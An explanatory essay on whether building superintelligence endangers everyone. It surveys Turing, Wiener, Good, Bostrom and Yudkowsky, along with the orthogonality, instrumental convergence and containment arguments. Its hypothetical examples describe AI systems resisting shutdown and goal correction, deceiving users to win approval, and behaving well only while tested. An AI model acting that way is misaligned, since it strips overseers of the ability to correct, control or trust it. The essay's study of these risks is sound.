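# The risk to everyone else from building an intelligence greater than our own, and whether it can be avoided

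## What is being built, who is exposed, and three versions of the claim

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking that matter. No such system exists, but several companies are trying to build one. Some researchers believe the attempt could cause human extinction, killing people who had no part in the decision along with those who made it. Mathematicians were already worried in the 1950s about machines slipping out of human control, though nobody then had a serious plan for building a superintelligence.

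Companies now have such plans and are open about them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements of purpose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was beginning to aim past human-level AI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Ilya Sutskever and two partners started Safe Superintelligence Inc., whose only goal and product is a safe superintelligence.

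### The terms

Writers define superintelligence in slightly different ways. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) require a system to be vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, omits the word "nearly". Amadori and colleagues also note a stricter usage, in which the system must surpass all of humanity combined. The exact threshold probably matters little to the question of danger. A chess program that far outplays the world champion is not a superintelligence, because it only plays chess. A system that designed drugs, wrote software and negotiated contracts better than any specialist would count, even if it wrote poor poems.

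An AI system is aligned if it pursues aims that its makers intended and that people could accept, and misaligned if it does not. Suppose a firm sets a system to raise the firm's customer satisfaction score, and the system does so by hiding the complaints form. The system is misaligned even though nothing has malfunctioned, because the firm wanted satisfied customers. The definition includes what people could accept because a system that faithfully carries out a tyrant's wishes does what its maker intended, but few would want to call it aligned.

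An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code runner. A chatbot can list the airlines that fly to Lisbon, but an agent told to get someone there by Friday will search for fares, compare them and enter the card number. If the flight is full, it will try another option without being told which one.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors rebuilt. A world government that no later generation could remove might be one, even if nobody died when it took power.

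An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in ability as AI systems design better AI systems. If one system takes twelve months to design its successor, and each later system takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit inside two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never reaches 24. This result depends on the assumption that the time keeps halving. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the intervals might stay level or lengthen, and then there would be no explosion.

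### Whose risk it is

Research has always been dangerous for some of the people who do it. A test pilot may die in the aircraft she is testing, but she knows the danger, is paid to face it, and can resign. If she crashes, investigators work out why, and the next aircraft is safer.

Very little of this carries over to an accident with a superintelligence. The people exposed include everyone alive, and nearly all of them are outsiders who neither do the research nor decide on it, and who cannot resign from it. Other research has also put outsiders at risk. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory infects the neighbours first and can then cross borders. But epidemics have so far left survivors who could tighten the rules and courts that could award damages. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate or to learn from the mistake, so the usual way of making a technology safe, which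 is to let it fail and then fix it, cannot work for this kind of failure.

Outsiders also stand to gain if the work goes well, for example from new medicines. So the complaint on their behalf is partly about harm and partly about someone else deciding to take the risk.

### From Turing to Yudkowsky and Soares

The British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, took up the idea in two talks. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers soon after they got started, and at some stage to take control. He took this picture from Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. In *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he considered the obvious remedy of switching off the power at strategic moments. He thought that even if this worked,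 we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Turing added only the expectation that control could pass from people to machines, and did not discuss what the machines would do with it or why that should be bad for anyone.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how people could lose control of a machine. He began with programs that played checkers. The better ones kept a record of past games and adjusted the weight they gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours they could beat the person who had programmed them, and their makers could no longer follow their tactics. Wiener saw that speed made the problem worse, because if a machine acts faster than people can understand it, they can criticise its conduct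 only after the damage is done. An off switch is of limited use to someone who does not know when to press it. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener drew from this a warning that people still repeat. If we hand our purposes to a machine that we cannot interrupt in time, we had better be sure that we have put in the purpose we really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". His grimmest case was a learning machine in charge of nuclear war. It would have to practise on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the scoring rules of the game departed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country. Much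 of the later argument is already in this example, in which a machine trains on a slightly wrong substitute for the real thing and there is no second attempt.

Wiener's argument did not depend on superintelligence, and he thought the brain would stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, combined the loss of control with runaway growth. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

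His better-known statement came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

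Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage tend to leave that condition out. The condition is odd because Good hoped the machine would explain how to control it, which it will do honestly only if it is already docile. In the first sentence of the paper, Good declared that human survival depends on building the machine early. But in a biographical note of 1998, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

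Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, complained in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pursued them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) credits Bostrom with demolishing the "null hypothesis" that the subject can safely wait. Bostrom compared several routes to superintelligence, including genetic enhancement and emulating human brains on computers, and judged AI the most plausible. He argued that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and that catastrophe is likely unless people take great care over which goal the system has. He also examined the precautions most people think of first, such as building a system that only answers questions, and found most of them surprisingly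 dangerous.

He also gave Good's explosion a rough formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it (Bostrom's "optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). While human engineers supply the effort, it rises slowly. Past a "crossover point", the system supplies most of the effort itself, so the effort rises with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if the difficulty stays constant, but only linear if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence.

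It is an open question which of the two to expect, and Brundage thought the book did little to settle it. He cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found little evidence that more money reliably speeds up a technology, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI might hit a wall of complexity. Bengio's view has since changed. Amadori and colleagues quote him as putting superhuman intelligence 5 to 20 years away, with 95% confidence.

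Bostrom concluded that superintelligence would be catastrophic if people managed it badly, which left open the possibility of managing it well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, reject that possibility, at least for the methods in use today. They write in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website, that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die, and that they do not mean this as hyperbole.

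Yudkowsky and Soares connected the claim to how engineers now make AI. Nobody writes a modern system's behaviour line by line. A training process adjusts billions of numbers that people cannot read, so, they argue, its makers cannot choose what it will end up wanting. They also made the claim with certainty, and they demand more because of it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, once described the purpose of Yudkowsky's institute as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. He and Soares now call for an international treaty that bans building an intelligence greater than our own.

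### Three claims and what would refute them

People who say that building a superintelligence "is dangerous" can mean different things, and much of the argument comes from switching between these meanings. It helps to distinguish three claims.

The weak claim is that nothing can bring the risk of building a superintelligence to zero. To refute it, someone would have to produce a method and show that it leaves no chance of catastrophe. A low estimate of the risk would not refute it, and neither would building a superintelligence without disaster, since a driver who gets home safely after ten drinks was still at risk on the way. OpenAI came close to conceding the weak claim when it launched a project on aligning superintelligence and wrote, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that it was "not guaranteed to succeed", though it was optimistic. That remark was about solving the main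 technical problems within four years, so it only approximates the weak claim. Accepting the weak claim does not settle whether to build a superintelligence, just as the risks of air travel and vaccines do not settle whether to have them.

The middle claim is that with present methods nobody can make the risk acceptably low, or show that it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz holds it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He wants no superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying is very low: "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". The post explains why he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks. The letter calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong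 public support for it. The AI Futures Project, a research group, takes a similar position. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence and proposes delaying it to 2040 so that the world is ready.

Refuting the middle claim requires a safety case, which is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also requires agreement on what counts as "enough", which no experiment will settle. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 2% can disagree about the middle claim because one thinks the risk is worth taking to cure most diseases and the other thinks taking it would be monstrous.

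The strong claim, held by Yudkowsky and Soares, is that building a superintelligence with present methods would almost certainly end in catastrophe. It is the easiest of the three to refute, because a convincing argument that humanity has even a one-in-five chance of avoiding catastrophe would be enough. The claim would also look like a bad forecast if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods and people were still alive and in charge a century later.

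The strong claim entails the middle one, since near-certain catastrophe is more risk than almost anyone would accept. It does not entail the weak claim, because the strong and middle claims are about present methods, while the weak claim covers every method anyone might ever find. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about today's techniques and still expect a future science of AI to eliminate the risk. A reader who finds them far too sure of themselves has so far rejected only the strong claim. If that reader puts the chance that everyone dies at one in ten, the middle claim still holds.

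## Why greater ability than the makers' is dangerous in itself

People who hold the weak, middle and strong claims disagree about how likely catastrophe is, but they mostly share one argument for why a more capable machine would be dangerous at all. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives a compact version of it. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, starts from premises that come to roughly this:

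1. People can build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world.
2. They can do it fairly soon.
3. Unless they make its goals match human values closely, the machine may develop very different goals and put those ahead of human welfare.

If people keep building more capable systems without learning how to set their goals, and the first two premises are true, they can soon build one that is far better than anyone at gaining and keeping control. If the third premise is also true, that system may be working towards something people would hate. Its aims and human welfare will probably compete sooner or later for things such as land, electricity or the power to switch the system off, and the system will be better equipped to win. Its makers therefore risk a conflict that humanity loses, perhaps permanently.

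Because the third premise contains the word "may", the argument shows only that a superintelligence might be catastrophic if its makers used a method that leaves its goals unsettled. This is a restricted form of the weak claim, since someone might one day find a method that settles the goals. The middle claim also requires that present methods don't settle them, or that nobody can tell whether they do.

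The strong claim replaces "may" with "almost certainly will", which is much harder to establish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) argues for it in four steps: ability doesn't stop at the human level, a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Someone who is 90% sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only 66% sure of the conclusion (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). To be 95% sure of the conclusion, they would have to be nearly 99% sure of every step. A 66% chance of catastrophe is appalling and amply supports the middle claim, but it isn't near-certainty.

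*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that severe harm is not the same as extinction. People live all over the world, in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. This argument applies less to the other kind of existential catastrophe, in which people survive but never regain control.

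### Whether such a machine is possible

Häggström rests the first premise on two assumptions. The first is that humans are probably far below the highest possible intelligence, because the evolution that produced them is an imperfect process. The second is that thinking is information processing, which doesn't require a biological brain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that the human birth canal can only widen so far before it interferes with walking upright, which limited the size of the brain. By contrast, engineers who want ten times the computing power can sometimes just connect ten times as many chips. The institute also cites the board game Go, in which programs went within about a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any record of human games, took three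 days to get from knowing nothing to outplaying everyone.

Go is a favourable case, though, because the rules are fixed, the score is always clear, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Drug trials, by contrast, are too slow to repeat that often. Go is therefore good evidence that machines don't stall at the human level when practice is fast, but much weaker evidence about how far they would get where practice is slow.

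Some critics object that "far more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning because intelligence is not one quantity. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt in passing that a single dimension can capture it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees, and defines an increase in intelligence using scores on many separate abilities. A mind becomes more intelligent when at least one score rises and none falls, so this definition doesn't require weighing arithmetic against tact.

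The first premise requires even less than that, because it covers only the abilities that matter for taking over. A system could be very bad at comforting a child and still be better than any government at finding flaws in software, raising money and planning ahead. The objection does count against the idea that intelligence is a single quantity and that every ability rises with it. Real systems will probably be much better at some things than others, and some may be dangerous well before they meet the definition of a superintelligence.

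Häggström rejects the objection that a program without a body can only produce text, because companies already give AI agents access to the internet and a persuasive system could get people to do its physical work. But ability alone isn't enough for an AI system to cause a catastrophe on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki list other conditions, including autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and weak safeguards. A superintelligence on a sealed computer whose output nobody ever read would harm no one, but it would also be useless, so companies wouldn't spend billions to build one.

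### How soon

The date a superintelligence is built makes little difference to whether it would be dangerous. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, points out that the basic worry is the same even if superintelligence is decades away. The date does matter to the middle and strong claims, because the sooner someone builds a superintelligence, the more its makers' methods will resemble today's.

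Forecasts have become much shorter. Müller and Cannon cite a survey, published in 2016, that gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 to 2050. Häggström reports that many experts now expect superintelligence in less than ten years. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out an AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still 20 years away.

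Häggström credits the research organisation METR with a way of measuring AI progress. Its researchers rate a task by how long a human expert needs to do it, and then test how long a task AI systems can complete. That length has grown exponentially. Suppose AI systems can do tasks that take an expert one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After four years, or eight doublings, they could do tasks that take 256 hours, which is more than six weeks of full-time work. We can only guess whether such a trend will continue. The tasks that are easiest to time and mark also tend to be the easiest to automate, and much of research consists of working out what the task should be.

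Superintelligence would arrive soonest if AI systems took over AI research. Häggström thinks a good deal depends on when machines become the most efficient AI researchers. The leading companies claim that their models will program better versions of themselves. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, doesn't believe it. He thinks nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence, and that it may be impossible or, if possible, many technical innovations away. In his view, making language models bigger won't be nearly enough, and people who talk about self-improvement are recycling a story from the 1960s so that they can discuss science fiction without engaging with technical detail.

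Nobody has a design for a superintelligence, as Newport says, but this matters less than it would for a bridge, because engineers don't train modern systems from a blueprint. Newport doesn't say which innovations are missing or why bigger models can't help find them. Häggström concedes that the idea of self-improvement was very idealised for decades, and thinks that observation has only recently begun to support it more firmly.

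To judge a company's claim that its AI is improving itself, we need to know how much of the research people still have to do. If machines do half the work instantly and people do the other half at their old pace, research goes twice as fast. If machines do 90%, it goes ten times as fast, and if they do 99%, a hundred times. A machine that writes nearly all the code may therefore speed up research only modestly if people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results.

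Newport does expect harm, but "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he cites this summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it answers many people's first reaction to the third premise, which is that a really intelligent machine would know better than to do something monstrous. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is a step towards something else, as buying a ticket is for someone who wants to be in Lisbon.

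The thesis is hard to deny on that definition, because the same planning skill can serve any end. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a twinge on Wednesday. We might call him irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and would schedule painful operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, a machine could devote enormous skill to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

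People find this hard to believe partly because every mind they have met is human. Bostrom gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different from each other but have nearly identical brains and are very similar when compared with the full range of possible minds.

The orthogonality thesis removes the reassurance that a highly intelligent system would have good goals, but it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates two claims that readers easily confuse. The first, which Bostrom argues for, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation. The second is that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. The second claim would be far more alarming, but it doesn't follow from the first. Engineers don't choose goals at random, and a company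 that wants a helpful assistant has some influence over what it gets.

Müller and Cannon object more deeply that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the whole range of human thinking and more. When they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue whatever goal one has. But people with general intelligence can think about their goals and change them. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win. Müller and Cannon therefore ask why a machine with general intelligence wouldn't reconsider its goals, and why a machine with only instrumental intelligence, like a program that plays superb chess and knows nothing else, would be dangerous.

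Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Believers in the danger suppose that the program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary for the same people to suppose that it would never think some things are more important than Go.

Häggström replies that the program could consider that thought but wouldn't accept it. He imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal, even though it understands ethics well enough to manipulate people with it.

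A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would normally keep that goal, but there are exceptions. Suppose a stronger machine threatens to destroy all the paperclips unless the first machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

This reply assumes that a machine's final goal can stay fixed while the machine thinks about it, and Häggström admits that the reasoning is a bit circular. The assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled such an agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical but gives the combination some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. If the combination has probability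 *p*, and the risk when it fails is *r*, the overall risk is at least (1 − *p*) × *r*, so a probability of one half would at most halve the risk.

Even a machine that obeyed the true morality might not spare us. Bostrom has suggested that if that morality required everyone to maximise pleasure, the machine would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are a poor design for that purpose, so the machine would have reason to convert them too.

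Goals might also drift towards one of several resting points, as rain falling on hills ends up in one valley or another, an idea Häggström credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. This possibility lies between a goal that never changes and a single goal on which every intelligent mind converges. The makers would then have less freedom to choose a goal, but they could try to start the machine where it would drift towards a good one. Nobody knows whether minds work like this. Müller and Cannon have given a reason to be less sure that an intelligent machine would keep a bad goal, but they would need a much stronger argument to show that it would drop one. They accept that a very capable instrumental AI could do great damage, and that the risk to humanity is worth investigating.

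### Why most goals favour staying switched on

The worry is that even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal, such as counting sand, might do dangerous things to achieve it. Omohundro (2008) opened the discussion by arguing that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully. He later summarized the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): a robot can't play chess when it is turned off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

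Suppose a chess robot's goal is to win as many games as it can. It wins 60% of its games and has time for 100 more, but its owner plans to unplug it after ten. It can expect six wins if it lets her, or 57 if it spends five games' worth of time stopping her. Its goal doesn't mention survival, but it wins more games by staying on. Money and computing power would also help it win. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes the robot acquiring money for chess books and tutors, and how a system could protect itself by spreading copies around.

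Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The more intelligent the agent, the more likely it is to notice that they help. Besides survival and resources, Bostrom includes keeping one's final goal unchanged, because an agent whose final goal changes is less likely to achieve the original one.

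The AI scientist Yann LeCun objects that humans evolved the urge to survive and dominate, and that a machine without that history would have no such urge. He may well be right about urges, but the argument doesn't rely on them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this reason. He observes that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet many people with very different aims fill one in every year because it saves them trouble.

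*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) makes a better objection. It argues that an optimising program searches for the best option among those its designers have defined, and that its goal has no meaning outside that set. A chess program with a thousand times more computing power will find better moves, but it won't bribe the referee, because bribery isn't one of its options. Müller and Cannon make much the same point when they ask how a program confined to an eight-by-eight board would act outside it.

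Chess programs have been superhuman for years without threatening anyone, because they can only choose chess moves. An agent with a web browser and a code runner is more worrying, because its makers have deliberately let it do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. Nielsen expects developers to keep giving systems this freedom, since personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better, at least by their buyers' standards, when they can act for themselves. The argument about self-preservation applies to a system that chooses actions by their consequences, has a goal that extends into the future, and can take its own shutdown into account. Companies are working towards systems with all three properties because customers will pay for them.

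Even then, Sienicki and Sienicki stress that not every capable AI must seek power, and that whether resources or continued operation become useful to a system depends on the system and its constraints. The philosopher David Thorstad has also pressed the question of how much power a system would seek. A reason to want some money is not a reason to seize the world. Most people want some money, but very few try to seize the world, partly because it would be difficult and other people would stop them.

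If its owners unplug robots that misbehave, a chess robot less capable than they are may do best to play well and cause no trouble. Bostrom describes agents that adopt honesty as a final goal so that others will deal with them. But such good behaviour depends on other people's ability to notice bad behaviour and punish it. Doubts about power-seeking seriously weaken the strong claim, which requires most misaligned superintelligences to take full control, but they do less damage to the weak claim, which requires only one to do so.

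### What training leaves open

Most of this would be harmless if engineers could write in the right goal, because a machine that preserved a good goal would be beneficial. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. The first is to know what its designers intended, provided that they can "successfully engineer the goal system", which training does not guarantee.

In training, people or another program score a system's answers, and the process adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose one assistant aims to help its users and another aims to win their approval. As long as the most helpful answer is also the one users like best, both assistants give the same answers and get the same scores, so training cannot favour one over the other. Their answers differ only when the second assistant can win more approval by deceiving someone, and by then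 it may be in use.

Häggström cites a growing body of research that finds seriously misaligned behaviour in existing AI systems, despite their developers' efforts to remove it. These findings show that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour people want, even in systems that people can still study and retrain. They don't show that the systems have fixed final goals like the one in the paperclip story. A trained system might instead have a jumble of habits that never form a coherent goal. Such a system would be less like Bostrom's relentless planner, but hardly easier to predict.

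Bostrom's second way to predict a superintelligence is inheritance. A digital copy of a human brain might keep the motives of the original. Language models may also pick up human motives, since they learn from an immense amount of human writing. That hope is reasonable, but these models learn to continue both a murderer's diary and a nurse's, and learning to imitate a motive may be quite different from having it.

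### What the makers lose

People often work with things they don't fully understand. They manage because they can usually predict roughly what the thing will do, check its work, and correct it when it goes wrong. All three become harder once the thing is more capable than they are.

An amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can predict the result but not the moves, because predicting the moves would take a grandmaster's skill. Bostrom's third method of prediction has the same limit. We can infer that a superintelligence would pursue whatever helps with most goals, and we can be surer of this the more intelligent it is, but its makers still wouldn't know which specific actions to guard against. Nielsen contrasts this with the climate, for which scientists could eventually build detailed physical models. A superintelligence could do something decisive that nobody can predict, because it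 is by definition far better at thinking than the people trying to predict it.

People can check a more capable machine's work more easily in some fields than in others. A finished sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, whether a person or a machine solved it. But there is no similarly simple check for a plan to reorganise the electricity grid. If the plan is better than any engineer could produce, engineers may have to judge it by whether the machine's earlier plans worked, and a misaligned machine could make sure that they did. It could also behave well in tests before its release if it could tell that it was being tested.

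The most serious loss is the ability to correct the machine. Most technology doesn't resist repair, and engineers can strengthen a badly designed bridge without it working against them. But a machine with the wrong final goal has a reason to stop its makers from correcting it, because a corrected machine would no longer pursue that goal. A machine less able than its makers would probably fail to stop them. Nielsen adds that by the time a machine is more able than its makers, people may not want to switch it off. Social media companies are already hard to shut down, whatever harm they do, because so many powerful interests depend on them.

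Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap, *G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>, between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. The gap widens if the first grows faster than the second. They add that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, and that a widening gap may still leave enough control. The formula is a way to frame the question and gives no threshold at which to worry.

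LeCun's most serious disagreement with the pessimists is about whether people can correct failures. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who believes that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ over how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Yampolskiy thinks there will be no second chance, while LeCun expects gradual development in which every breakthrough spreads quickly and countermeasures follow. He thinks that if an AI tries to manipulate you, your own AI assistant will be at least as smart and will filter it out, as a spam filter does with junk mail.

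LeCun's picture is plausible if many systems improve at about the same rate and some of them are reliably on our side. Meeting the second condition means solving the original problem, because a superintelligent defender also needs the right goals. If the defenders and the attackers are both misaligned, people will be unable to affect the outcome.

The economist Robin Hanson's comparison of advanced AI to children who surpass their parents shows that being surpassed is not a disaster in itself. Each generation hands over the world to people it cannot control, some of whom are far more able and have values their grandparents would have found shocking, and nobody calls this a catastrophe. But children share their parents' design, so their minds are close to their parents' in Bostrom's space of possible minds, and they grow up among millions of others who are about as able as they are. They usually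 cannot get rid of their parents at will, and few would want to.

Our distant descendants may be just as alien to us with or without AI, as a defender of the comparison could argue, but that change would take many lifetimes, so people alive now would not have to live through it in a decade. Whether it would be acceptable for humanity to give way to worthy successors is also a question of values, on which outsiders may disagree with the researchers.

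### If the machine obeys

Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks people pay too much attention to the case of a machine that pursues the wrong goals. He worries most about the power that a superintelligence would confer, whether the machine or a person uses it.

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that would cause a devastating pandemic, and to help release it. Such people exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific training, and police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian he quotes. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Its members were willing to do far worse but lacked the competence, which a superintelligence could supply.

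A machine that helped the cultist would be obedient without being aligned. Nielsen thinks that building machines that refuse such requests is an unstable solution, because armies and many open-source developers will want systems without the restrictions, and the techniques for building a safe system are easy to reuse for an unsafe one. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to give far more help with producing pandemic agents. Nielsen also argues that alignment research can make things worse. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success helped to set off the race towards superintelligence.

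His argument depends on there being some cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or come close to it. He calls this a "recipe for ruin" and acknowledges that nobody yet knows of one. He takes seriously the reply that institutions would cope, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and would have superintelligent help. He expects institutions to cope in the short term, as they have with thousands of earlier inventions. But he doubts whether they can keep up when discoveries that might have taken centuries arrive in a few years, because some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against.

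If he is right, even a perfect method of setting a machine's goals would leave some risk, which supports the weak claim better than anything in Häggström's three premises. The obvious way to stop dangerous machines from spreading is for one organisation to have the only superintelligence and prevent others from getting one. But if nobody could ever remove that organisation, its rule might itself be an existential catastrophe.

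## Whether proof or testing can rule the danger out

Someone who accepts that a superintelligence could be dangerous may still hope to find out whether a particular one is before it is switched on, either by proving that it is safe or by testing it. A proof without gaps would refute the weak claim, because it would leave no chance of catastrophe. Tests can't rule out catastrophe completely, but enough good ones might refute the middle claim by showing that the risk is low.

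### Whether a program will ever stop

The best-known argument that proof must fail starts from the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. This is easy to answer for a program that adds two numbers and prints the result, or for one that counts upwards for ever. It is much harder for a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether that program stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742. Running it may not help, because a program that is still going after a year could still stop later.

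In the 1930s Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is known as the halting problem. The usual proof starts by supposing that some procedure, H, always gives the right answer. We could then write another program, C, which reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. C runs for ever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run for ever. When C is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot always be right.

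In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, with a journal version in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no checker can read any program and its input and always correctly report whether running it would harm people. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so a perfect harm checker would also reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

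"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. It concludes that containment is impossible in principle, where containment means blocking the superintelligence whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. The paper also uses Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. If superintelligence is such a property, no general procedure can tell whether a program is superintelligent.

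### What the theorem leaves open

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is very pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, notes that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs. No checker can be right about every program, but one might still be right about the particular program that developers want to run. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) likewise notes that any procedure for deciding whether programs halt must fail on infinitely many cases but can still answer others correctly. Engineers can also choose to build a program that they know how to check.

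The theorem concerns a checker that stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one run. Cautious overseers could instead refuse to run anything they haven't proved safe. They would reject a great many harmless programs, but no harmful ones would get past them. They would certainly reject the program in the proof, which contains an open instruction to harm people. The theorem doesn't settle whether any useful programs would pass.

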